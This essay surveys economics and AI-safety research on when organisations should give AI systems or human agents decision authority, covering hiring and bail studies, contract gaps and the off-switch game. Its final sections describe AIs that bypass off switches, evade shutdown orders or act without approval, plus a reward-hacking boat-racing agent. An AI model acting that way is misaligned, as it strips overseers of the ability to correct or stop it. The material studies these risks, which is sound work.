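The problem remains even when the manager agrees with the company about candidates. If α is 1 and effort costs e²/2, any imperfect AI lowers the company's payoff, because the manager still bears the whole cost of the interviews and the company loses more when the manager skips them. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* finds a similar decline in its own model, where a better but unreliable AI can reduce workers' output while they still have effort to withdraw.

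Leaving an AI unused is also hard, because the company gains by running it if the manager returns without a candidate. A manager who foresees this will work less from the start, so the company may have to avoid buying the AI at all.

### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues classify AI systems by who should have authority and whether the company would want the AI to be better or worse.

| | AI has authority | Human has authority |
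|---|---|---|
| Company prefers a better AI | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| Company prefers a worse AI | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

A replacement AI is close to perfect and has little bias, so the company should keep improving it until it needs no human. That may require training data from repeated experiments in addition to the company's existing records.

An augmentation AI is much weaker, and it works with people who share most of the company's aims and whose effort hardly depends on the AI. These people keep decision authority, and every improvement to the AI is worthwhile. Records of past human decisions may be good enough to train it.

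When an unreliable AI has authority, the company still needs people to work for the occasions when it fails. If people work much less when the AI is more reliable, the company may gain by making the AI less reliable than it could be. For example, the manager from the previous section can do either a full set of interviews, at a cost of 0.4, or none. The manager does the interviews if the AI's reliability is 0.59, and the company gets 0.92, but does none if the reliability is 0.8, and the company gets 0.80.

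When effort costs e²/2, the company's payoff falls and then rises as the AI becomes more reliable, so the best choice is either the most reliable AI available or none. Athey and colleagues associate unreliable AI with people whose aims differ widely from the company's, but this can hold only up to a point, because it is not worth encouraging effort from someone whose aims are very different. With β at 0.3, the AI should have authority at every level of reliability only if α is at most 0.59, and the payoff falls with E at first only if α is above 0.5.

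### An AI that the manager wants to avoid

An antagonistic AI leaves the human in charge and motivates them by making bad suggestions. Suppose that when the AI succeeds, it proposes the company's favourite only with probability μ. Otherwise it proposes a candidate worth ᾱ to the company and β̄ to the manager, where ᾱ is no more than α and β̄ is no more than β. A manager with authority then chooses effort so that

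{1 − E[μβ + (1 − μ)β̄]}b = g′(e_H).

As μ falls, the manager finds the AI's proposals less attractive and works harder to avoid depending on them. When the AI has authority, its bias doesn't have this effect, because the manager's work matters only if the AI finds nothing.

In the example with E = 0.4, an unbiased AI leads to 88% effort and a payoff of 0.752. Suppose half of the AI's proposals are instead candidates worth 0.5 to the company and nothing to the manager. Effort rises to 94% and the payoff rises to 0.770. With effort costing e²/2 and b equal to 1, a little bias is worthwhile when

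(β − β̄)(α − E) > βE(1 − ᾱ).

The left side is 0.12 here and the right side is 0.06. A footnote in the working paper has α instead of β on the right side, which would make that side 0.16 and wrongly rule out the bias.

Bias can raise effort only to the level that the manager would choose without an AI, because a manager with authority can refuse any proposal. In this example the company would do better still without the AI, getting 0.8. A biased AI can be the best choice when a manager working alone sometimes fails to find a candidate. If effort cost slightly more, so that the manager alone succeeded 90% of the time, the company would get 0.720 with no AI, 0.717 with the unbiased AI and 0.740 with an AI that made only the unattractive proposals.

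### The recruiter experiment

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people do better with a weaker AI. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so the correct answers were known.

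One group of recruiters had no AI. The other groups had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they learned its accuracy from the instructions. The first 12 résumés were for practice and came with feedback. The results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

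| Recruiters' AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence. On that scale, the weaker AI led by about 0.2 points (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The advantage came from recruiters with more experience in human resources. Among them, the weaker AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the better one by 1.0. Among less experienced recruiters, the weaker AI raised it by 0.4 percentage points and the better one by 2.5.

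The difference in time is much clearer, but it only partly fits the theory. In the model by Athey and colleagues, people work hardest when they have no AI. The recruiters with the better AI were not significantly faster than those without one, while those with the weaker AI took 50% longer. This last group did not open significantly more sections of each résumé, so they may have spent the extra time weighing the AI's advice against their own view.

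Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Their overrides lowered that to 74%, while the overrides of recruiters with the weaker AI made almost no difference overall. By this standard, the recruiters with the better AI gave too much weight to their own opinions. A company that could automate the task would be about ten percentage points more accurate using the 85% AI alone than using a recruiter assisted by either imperfect AI. The experiment is therefore relevant mainly to companies that must leave the final decision to a person.

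Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time. Recruiters with the better AI were right slightly more often than those with no AI, although Ethan Mollick writes in his book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Collins quotes, that they did worse.

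Another experiment suggests that reduced effort does less damage. Agarwal and colleagues studied fact-checkers and found that the loss from lower effort was too small to justify hiding or weakening the AI's predictions.

A better AI can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to effort. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), this happens because people misjudge how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own or how much to trust it. In a simulation, correcting their trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost none with a weak one. If a company's results get worse after an AI upgrade, it should therefore check whether its staff are doing less before it blames reduced effort.

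### When people decide what to check after seeing the advice

Dell'Acqua explains the recruiters' behaviour with a model in which a person sees the AI's prediction and can then pay a fixed cost to learn the truth. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a full check costs 0.1. If the AI gives an applicant a 92% chance of being suitable, the recruiter accepts the prediction and is wrong 8% of the time. If a weaker AI gives only an 85% chance, the recruiter checks and is always right. The model does not cover the situation in the experiment, where the recruiters' own efforts were less accurate than the better AI.

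Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, assume instead that people choose how much to investigate, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty they remove. They measure decision quality by expected payoff before subtracting this cost, since an organisation often sees the decision but not the effort behind it.

AI advice provably never lowers the average quality of decisions when only two states are possible, such as a patient having a disease or not having it. Suppose a doctor keeps testing until the probability of disease is either below 10% or above 90%. Advice that moves the doctor's estimate from 50% to 70% doesn't change those stopping points, so the doctor ends up just as certain as without the advice. Advice that moves the estimate to 95% ends the testing and leaves the doctor more certain than the tests would have.

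The two models give different answers for yes-or-no decisions because they treat the effort of checking differently. In Dell'Acqua's model, a check takes the same effort however confident the person already is, whereas in the model by Chen and colleagues, someone who is nearly certain can settle the remaining doubt with little effort. An organisation therefore has more reason to worry that a more reliable AI will serve it worse when checking requires one large step, such as an interview, than when people can look up one fact at a time.

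AI advice can do harm when there are three states, even if people can investigate gradually. In an example by Chen and colleagues, 30% of patients have a mild condition (treatment is worth 1), 10% have a severe one (worth 3) and 60% have one that treatment makes worse (worth −3). The AI identifies every severe case but cannot tell the remaining patients apart.

| | No AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
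| Average value of the treatment decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Average cost of the doctor's investigation | 0.244 | 0 |
| Doctor's payoff after that cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates because the tests might reveal a severe or a mild case. Once the AI has found the severe cases, finding the mild ones is no longer worth the doctor's effort, so those patients go untreated. Decision quality falls by 17.6%, although the doctor is better off and has reasoned correctly.

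An AI that could also identify the mild cases would raise the value of the decision to 0.6, so a weaker AI would not necessarily be the best response. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some AI advice does harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions, because people then rely on it more and investigate less.

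The harm can be small. In another example, staff sort cases into three important categories and one routine category. The AI's advice leads them to pay more attention to the routine category and less to the important ones, but the quality of their decisions falls by only 0.6%.

### Alternatives that keep the AI's quality

An organisation can ask people to form a view before they see the AI's prediction. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports an experiment in which 130 people attempted two well-known brain teasers. Those without AI answered 33% correctly, compared with 49% for those who could consult ChatGPT from the start. A third group answered alone first and could then consult ChatGPT, and their accuracy rose from 38% to 67%.

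The third group may have done better because they consulted the AI more. Participants chose from prepared prompts, and those who first answered alone used about twice as many as those who had ChatGPT from the start. ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were always right, so the result does not show that the third group became better at checking the AI.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no overall benefit from the same approach when 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis after giving their own and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps,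 which matter most for patients, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

Going second also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when clinicians entered their views first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organisation that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the AI produce its analysis before it receives the human's.

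In the model by Athey and colleagues, asking the manager to commit to an opinion before the AI reports would not restore effort. The manager already chooses how hard to work before the AI reports, and works less because the AI may provide a good answer later. Committing first would help only if the first opinion itself mattered to the manager, for instance because it affected their pay.

Another possibility is to show people the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help for people checking whether sentences were factually correct. Search results and selected evidence raised their accuracy to 73.3%, a significant improvement over no assistance. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence produced no significant improvement, perhaps because these helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

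The largest gain in the hiring example comes from an AI that reports first and reliably flags the cases it cannot solve, so the manager works only on those. With a reliability of 0.6, such an AI would bring the company a payoff of 0.92, compared with 0.8 if the AI is unused and 0.728 if the same AI has authority but doesn't flag cases.

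## Giving the AI authority when the human agent has other aims

In the hiring example so far, the manager's favourite candidate has been worth 80% as much to the company as the company's own favourite. A manager who hires friends or discriminates by race may choose people who are worth much less. Giving the AI authority limits the harm, because the manager's choice then matters only when the AI finds nobody.

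With E = 0.4, β = 0.3 and effort costing e²/2, the manager's effort is 88% with authority and 60% without it, whatever α is. The company's payoffs, with B = 1, are

Human authority: 0.048 + 0.88α

AI authority: 0.4 + 0.36α.

| Congruence (α) | Company's payoff, human authority | Company's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.840 | 0.724 |
| 0.8 | 0.752 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 | 0.576 | 0.616 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.544 |
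| 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.472 |

The AI should decide once α falls below about 0.68, even though the manager then puts in less effort, which lowers the company's payoff. When α is 0.6, giving the AI authority would raise the payoff by 0.141 if the manager kept working as hard, but the fall in effort reduces that gain by 0.101.

For this cost function, the cut-off is

α = (1 − Eβ)/(2 − β − E).

If β were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the cut-off would rise to 0.91. A manager who is almost as happy with the company's favourite as with their own works nearly as hard without authority, so the company loses little by taking it away. The company therefore needs to know how much the manager dislikes its choices as well as how much the manager's choices hurt it. The working paper by Athey and colleagues gives a simpler condition for AI authority, αβ ≤ 1, but this is always true and results from the inverted effort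 ratio.

The model assumes that the manager's favourite is always better for the company than an empty post. Suppose instead that hiring the manager's favourite would give the company a payoff of −0.5. Under human authority, the company's payoff would be −0.392. If the AI had authority, the company could refuse that candidate. A manager who expected the refusal would propose the company's favourite whenever the AI failed, since that is worth 0.3 to the manager and an empty post is worth nothing. Effort would fall to 18%, but the company's payoff would be 0.508.

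### Information the AI cannot use

These calculations assume that the company can verify whatever the manager reports. In practice, it often can't verify a manager's impression from an interview, so giving the AI authority may mean losing that information altogether.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models this loss. The principal sees the AI's prediction and then either acts on it or hands the case to an agent who has private information but different preferences. One of Xu's examples is a child protection agency whose social workers investigate too rarely because investigations are a burden to them.

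Suppose an agency assigns a loss of 7 to missing a child in danger and a loss of 3 to a needless investigation. The agency should investigate whenever the probability of danger is above 30%, but the social worker does so only above 60%. Xu proves that handing a case to the agent is strictly better only if the agent's information could lead to either action and the principal, knowing the same facts, would agree with both. In this example, the social worker's information must sometimes put the probability of danger below 30%, sometimes above 60%, and never in between.

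The table applies this to 300 reports for which the AI predicts a 70% probability of danger.

| Social worker's possible estimates | Cost if the agency investigates every report | Cost if the social worker decides |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or 75% | 270 | 270 |
| 50% or 90% | 270 | 570 |
| 20% or 95% | 270 | 170 |

In the second row, the social worker leaves 150 reports uninvestigated, and 75 of those children are in danger. The social worker in the first row knows less and does less damage. A better-informed social worker can therefore make an agency worse off if the agency must let a person decide every case. This can't happen if the agency can choose who decides each case, because it can always act on the AI's prediction itself.

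Xu therefore warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can lead to worse decisions than having no human. Xu interprets Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a requirement always to delegate. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but that does not necessarily mean a person must make every final decision.

When a person must make the decision, the principal can still influence them through the AI's design. Suppose the AI estimates a 50% probability of danger for half of a group of reports and 80% for the other half. If it instead labels them all "high risk", a social worker with no other information will put the probability at 65% for each report and investigate them all. Xu finds that the best AI to give a misaligned agent may withhold information in this way.

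### Telling knowledge from bias

In Xu's model, the principal knows the agent's preferences and how good the agent's information is. A real organisation has to infer both from what its agents do, and frequent overrides could indicate either knowledge or bias.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied this problem at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whoever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. The researchers measured a hire's quality mainly by how long the person stayed, because half of the completed jobs lasted 99 days or less and the firms paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test made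 jobs last about 25% longer.

In the study's model, managers make more exceptions to the test's ranking if they have better private information, and also if they are more biased or mistaken. If private information were the only reason for exceptions, managers who made more of them would hire better workers. If they hired worse workers instead, that would show that bias or error also plays a part.

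To compare managers fairly, Hoffman and colleagues divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and a manager hires three greens and one yellow. Choosing the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. The largest number possible is 20, from hiring four yellows over all five greens, so the exception rate is 10%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

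Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with others at the same location. Managers also passed over some applicants and hired them in a later month. Among these applicants, greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, though that difference could be due to chance. Where the firms recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive workers.

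The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The main result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They compared managers with one another but did not estimate what share would do better than a rule of always following the test. They add that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs.

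Angelova and colleagues estimated that share at only 10% for bail judges, using data on 62 judges and 37,855 cases. The judges overrode 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release, or 18% overall. About 15.9% of the defendants they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

Judges who did worse than the algorithm may have had other aims. The law in that city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some may have cared more about violent crime or racial disparities. The researchers repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct and for defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group of defendants. When the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% did worse. Other aims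 are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Two further tests suggest that the weaker judges were reacting to noise. The first compared judges with a model trained to predict their decisions from the information in the file. The weaker judges did worse than the model, while the better judges outperformed it and so must have known something useful that it did not capture. In the second test, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges showed no significant change.

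A judge may also detain people to avoid blame for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because they made judges less liable for mistakes. AI advice can therefore change a self-interested agent's behaviour without taking away the agent's authority. But judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

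### Shortlists and strategic automation

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which the AI narrows down the options and a person chooses among those that remain. The person has final authority, and there is no separate principal whose aims the decision should serve. Nobody misreports anything, but the person is sometimes wrong about which option they prefer, and the AI may rank the options differently.

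In one example, a driver prefers the first of three routes but has a 10% chance of mistakenly choosing the second. If a navigation app offers only the first and third, the driver always chooses correctly. An app that shared the driver's preferences would offer the first and second, and the chance of a mistake would remain 10%. Song and colleagues prove that people benefit when the AI disagrees with them about the options they value least, and lose when it ranks their favourite too low. For options in between, disagreement can help fairly accurate people but tends to hurt those who make many mistakes.

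The result concerns what the person wants, which can conflict with what their employer wants. Suppose the driver works for a haulage company and likes the first route because it passes a friend's house. The app that helps the driver most then guarantees the detour, while the company would want that route left off the shortlist.

Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2024), in *Strategic automation and decision-making authority*, study a principal who either decides or delegates to a biased manager. Automation affects whether the principal delegates, but no machine makes the decision. In their example, a car company's executive must decide how far to favour electric cars over petrol cars. The manager of the electric division knows more about that division's conditions, but gives the petrol division's profits only a fraction, w, of the weight given to the electric division's.

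Automating a division's tasks makes its output depend less on the executive's or manager's decision. If the manager decides, the company should automate the petrol division to protect it from the manager's bias. If the executive decides, it should automate the electric division, which reduces the damage from the executive's ignorance. Suppose the company can automate a share ζ of one division's tasks, where ζ is less than 1. The executive should keep authority if

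ζ ≥ 3 − 1/w.

The executive should always decide personally if w is below one-third and always delegate if it is at least one-half. When w is 0.4, the executive should delegate if the company can automate less than half of a division, and decide personally if it can automate more. Automation can therefore cause managers to lose their authority even when it replaces only the work of people below them.

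A manager without authority can still distort the information that reaches the executive. Dogan and colleagues find that the manager's reports are least informative when the company automates the electric division, and become less informative as automation increases. Automating that division is still best for the executive because it reduces the need for the manager's information.

### Limiting overrides

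A company can also let people override the AI within limits. Suppose two managers each make 100 hires. Green hires stay 110 days on average, people hired as exceptions based on the manager's knowledge stay 130, and those hired as exceptions out of favouritism stay 90. The first manager makes five exceptions, all based on knowledge. The second makes the same five and another 15 for friends.

| Rule | First manager's average | Second manager's average |
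|---|---|---|
| No limit | 111 days | 108 days |
| At most five exceptions, best ones kept | 111 days | 111 days |
| At most five exceptions, friends kept | – | 109 days |
| No exceptions | 110 days | 110 days |

A company should not necessarily forbid all exceptions, even though the study of hiring tests found that managers who made more of them had worse hires. A ban would worsen the first manager's hires and improve the second's. How much a cap on exceptions helps depends on which ones a biased manager gives up.

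In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2021) finds that the best contract can sometimes be a simple one that lets the manager accept any group of applicants whose average test score is high enough. Suppose five applicants score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the manager must fill three jobs with an average score of at least 75. Alongside the top two, the manager can hire the applicant who scored 60 but not the one who scored 50. A rule that allowed one exception to the test ranking would permit either hire. The average rule limits the total departure from the test, so a manager who wants a weak scorer has to fill the other jobs with strong scorers.

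Another option is to require approval or a stated reason. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the officers who prepare reports for judges can recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They recommend overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring people to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and auditing a sample of agreements. If only overrides needed a reason, people could avoid writing one by accepting every AI recommendation.

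When agents write down their reasons, the organisation can also check whether those reasons predict outcomes. The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. A prejudiced manager can still write down an acceptable reason, so the organisation needs to compare the reasons with outcomes.

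It could also reserve authority for people with a good record. Judges' past performance predicted their later performance. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm's, that was one percentage point worse, the rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points worse. But the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify who was good. The average judge released about 500 defendants, so with a true misconduct rate of 15%, chance alone could move the observed rate about 3 points in either direction, more than the 2.4 points that overrides added on average. A hiring manager who fills 20 jobs a year would need decades to build a comparable record.

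### Bias in the AI and its data

An AI that learned from past human decisions may have the same bias as the people it replaces. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) cites a hiring tool trained on the résumés of successful applicants, most of whom were men.

In the worked example with α = 0.6, giving the AI authority is better only if the AI's choices are worth at least 89% as much as the company's favourite, assuming the manager likes them equally well. If the AI has learned to pick the manager's favourite, the company gets 0.456 whoever has authority. It would get 0.6 without the AI, because the manager would work harder.

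The developer of the test in the hiring study matched applicants' answers with their later performance at work, so the test did not simply copy managers' choices. But performance records exist only for people whom managers hired. An algorithm is also not necessarily fairer than the person it replaces. Angelova and colleagues estimate that, among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm.

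Agents may also distort the data the AI uses, for example by leaving facts out of a file or exaggerating an interview rating. Taking authority away from them can give them a reason to do so. Suppose the manager could lower the AI's reliability from 0.4 to 0.2 by keeping poor records, and would lose nothing personally by doing so.

| Who has authority | Manager's payoff, E = 0.4 | Manager's payoff, E = 0.2 |
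|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.300 | 0.380 |
| Human | 0.507 | 0.502 |

A manager without authority gains from spoiling the AI's data, because the AI then finds the company's favourite less often and the manager's proposals count more. With α at 0.6, this would reduce the company's payoff from 0.616 to 0.584. A manager with authority slightly prefers the more reliable AI because it helps when their own search fails. A company that gives the AI authority because it distrusts a manager should therefore use data the manager does not control, such as a test that applicants take online.

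## When the AI's aims are uncertain or wrong

Moving a decision from a self-interested manager to an AI helps a company only if the AI serves the company better. In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI always pursues the company's aims, although they acknowledge that somebody must first define those aims and encode them digitally. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can do this completely, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete employment contract.

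### Gaps in contracts and in objectives

A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas is incomplete, because it does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The table applies Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison to an AI that hires staff.

| Why contracts have gaps | A similar gap in the hiring AI's objective |
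|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of every situation | The designer never considered applicants returning from a long illness |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | The company does not pay for separate criteria for rare jobs |
| A court could not verify some facts | No known method can train the AI to recognise a good colleague |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The company plans to correct the objective after seeing the first hires |

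An AI can score well on the written objective and still fail at the task. When OpenAI rewarded an AI for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, the AI kept circling to hit the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

People fill many of the gaps in their own contracts. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box they carry across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker will walk around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot whose reward depends only on how many boxes it carries has no reason to avoid the vase.

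Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible would not solve the problem, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI must predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation, and count the condemnation as a reason against those actions. They consider this a different task from learning what one person prefers.

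Adding measurable goals can make matters worse. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, the teacher may neglect teaching creative problem-solving, so a school may do better by paying a fixed salary. Similarly, a hiring AI strongly rewarded for choosing people who stay may pick worse colleagues. A weaker reward for retention could lead to better hires overall.

### What a wrong objective costs

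The following calculation extends the hiring example and does not come from Athey and colleagues. With α at 0.8 and the other figures as before, an AI with authority and a reliability of 0.9 brings the company 0.908, compared with 0.8 without an AI. Now suppose that a share m of the AI's choices cost the company K instead of yielding 1. The manager's effort stays the same, so the company's payoff becomes

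0.908 − 0.9m(1 + K).

If K is 10, the company does better with no AI once m passes about 1.1%. Giving the manager authority over the AI would not help if the manager cannot recognise the harmful choices, because the manager would accept them whenever their own search failed. The company would then get 0.798 when m is about 1.1%.

The table shows the largest share of harmful choices at which AI authority is still at least as good as no AI.

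| Cost of a harmful choice (K) | Reliability of 0.9 | Reliability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.20% |

Even perfect reliability raises the limit only a little, because a wrong objective means that the AI is looking for the wrong thing.

A company would also struggle to tell which side of the limit it is on. If 1.1% of the AI's choices are harmful, an auditor who checks 100 at random will find none of the harmful ones about a third of the time. The auditor would need to see about 270 harmless choices in a row to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Auditing past choices also won't catch errors that occur only in situations that have not yet come up, as with the vase.

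### The off-switch game

The company could tolerate a higher rate of harmful proposals if someone could stop them in time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when an AI has a reason to let a person do this. The AI's objective is to maximise the human's payoff, but it does not know what that payoff will be. It has three options:

- Act without asking.
- Stop, which gives a payoff of zero.
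- Propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the AI off.

If an AI can bypass its off switch, the person holding the switch has formal authority but the AI has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. The game therefore models whether the AI would give real authority back to the person.

Suppose an AI that buys supplies for a company has found a deal. It estimates a 70% probability of a gain of 10 and a 30% probability of a loss of 20. Acting without asking is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the human always knows whether the deal is good, deferring to the human is worth 7 on average, because the human approves good deals and blocks bad ones.

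Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who never errs is at least as good as the AI's other options, and strictly better if the AI thinks its proposed action could turn out to be good or bad. The reasoning resembles Good's theorem about free information, with the human's decision as the information.

People do make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that works for any error rate. Let p be the probability of a gain G, let L be the size of the possible loss, and suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε whether the deal is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

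p(1 − ε)G − (1 − p)εL.

Their theorem as printed has a slip in the last term, where it uses the probability that the human is right about a harmful action instead of the probability that the human is wrong. The proof has the correct version. If acting is better than stopping, the AI should defer when

ε < (1 − p)L / [pG + (1 − p)L].

| AI's estimated probability of a gain | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no errors | Value of deferring, 10% errors | Highest error rate at which the AI defers |
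|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |

An uncertain AI should defer even to someone who is wrong almost half the time, whereas an AI that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is almost always right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the AI's estimate of the payoff follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the AI's next best option is

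σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

Responsiveness is the average rate at which approval becomes more likely as the payoff rises. A correction is any decision that goes against the AI's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and the second is the payoff that would be lost if the corrections were random. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because whether the child pressed it would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

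A designer could make the AI defer more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this reduced the value of the AI to its user, and the loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from.

The game also leaves out the time it takes a human to review a proposal. When the AI is 99% sure, even a human who never makes mistakes adds only 0.2 per decision. If the time spent on each approval is worth more than that, the AI should act without asking. An overloaded manager might also approve proposals without reading them, which could push the error rate above 2%.

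### When the AI does not defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain of its objective will defer only to a human who never errs. That makes sense if the objective is right, but if it is wrong, the off switch fails when the company most needs it.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1, while a risky action gains 2 in half of all cases and loses 50 in the other half. The human knows which case applies. One AI in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54 and takes the risky action whatever the human says. Faulty AIs therefore lose 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other cases bring at most 2 each, so the average is negative.

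Adding an off switch does not help if the AI decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order, the human can request the safe action and shut down any AI that does something else, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty AI may still find a way to avoid any situation where the human could give the order.

The AI can also have the right objective and still not defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure the user would benefit. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. An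 answer might mislead because of a bad connection, or because users do not always know or say what they want.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because deferring, unlike learning, takes away the option of ignoring the user's answer. If 2% of answers are misleading, hearing the answer cannot hurt the assistant, but the assistant would book the hotel even if the user said no. Neth adds that Good's theorem itself may not apply, for example if designers build an AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

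Neth therefore concludes that the game does not achieve its purpose. It was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, but they must instead give the AI the right initial probabilities, which may be equally hard. An AI that learns preferences from people's choices might also become more certain over time and so defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human is not perfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

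A company can allow for the chance that an AI overestimates its own accuracy. Suppose the AI buying supplies is 99% sure of a gain, and the human it can ask errs in 5% of cases. By its own calculation, the AI should act without asking. If its estimate is correct, the company loses about 0.3 per decision by making it ask. If the true probability of a gain is only 70%, the company gains about 5.4 by making it ask. The company should require the AI to ask if there is more than about a 5% chance that the true probability is 70% rather than 99%.

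*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes building such a requirement into the AI. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet every condition for accepting correction in all situations where the AI could shut down, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. He instead gives the AI five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing the task. No gain on the task can therefore justify a failure to defer. Designers would still have to specify deference correctly, so Carey's objection about programming errors also applies to this proposal.

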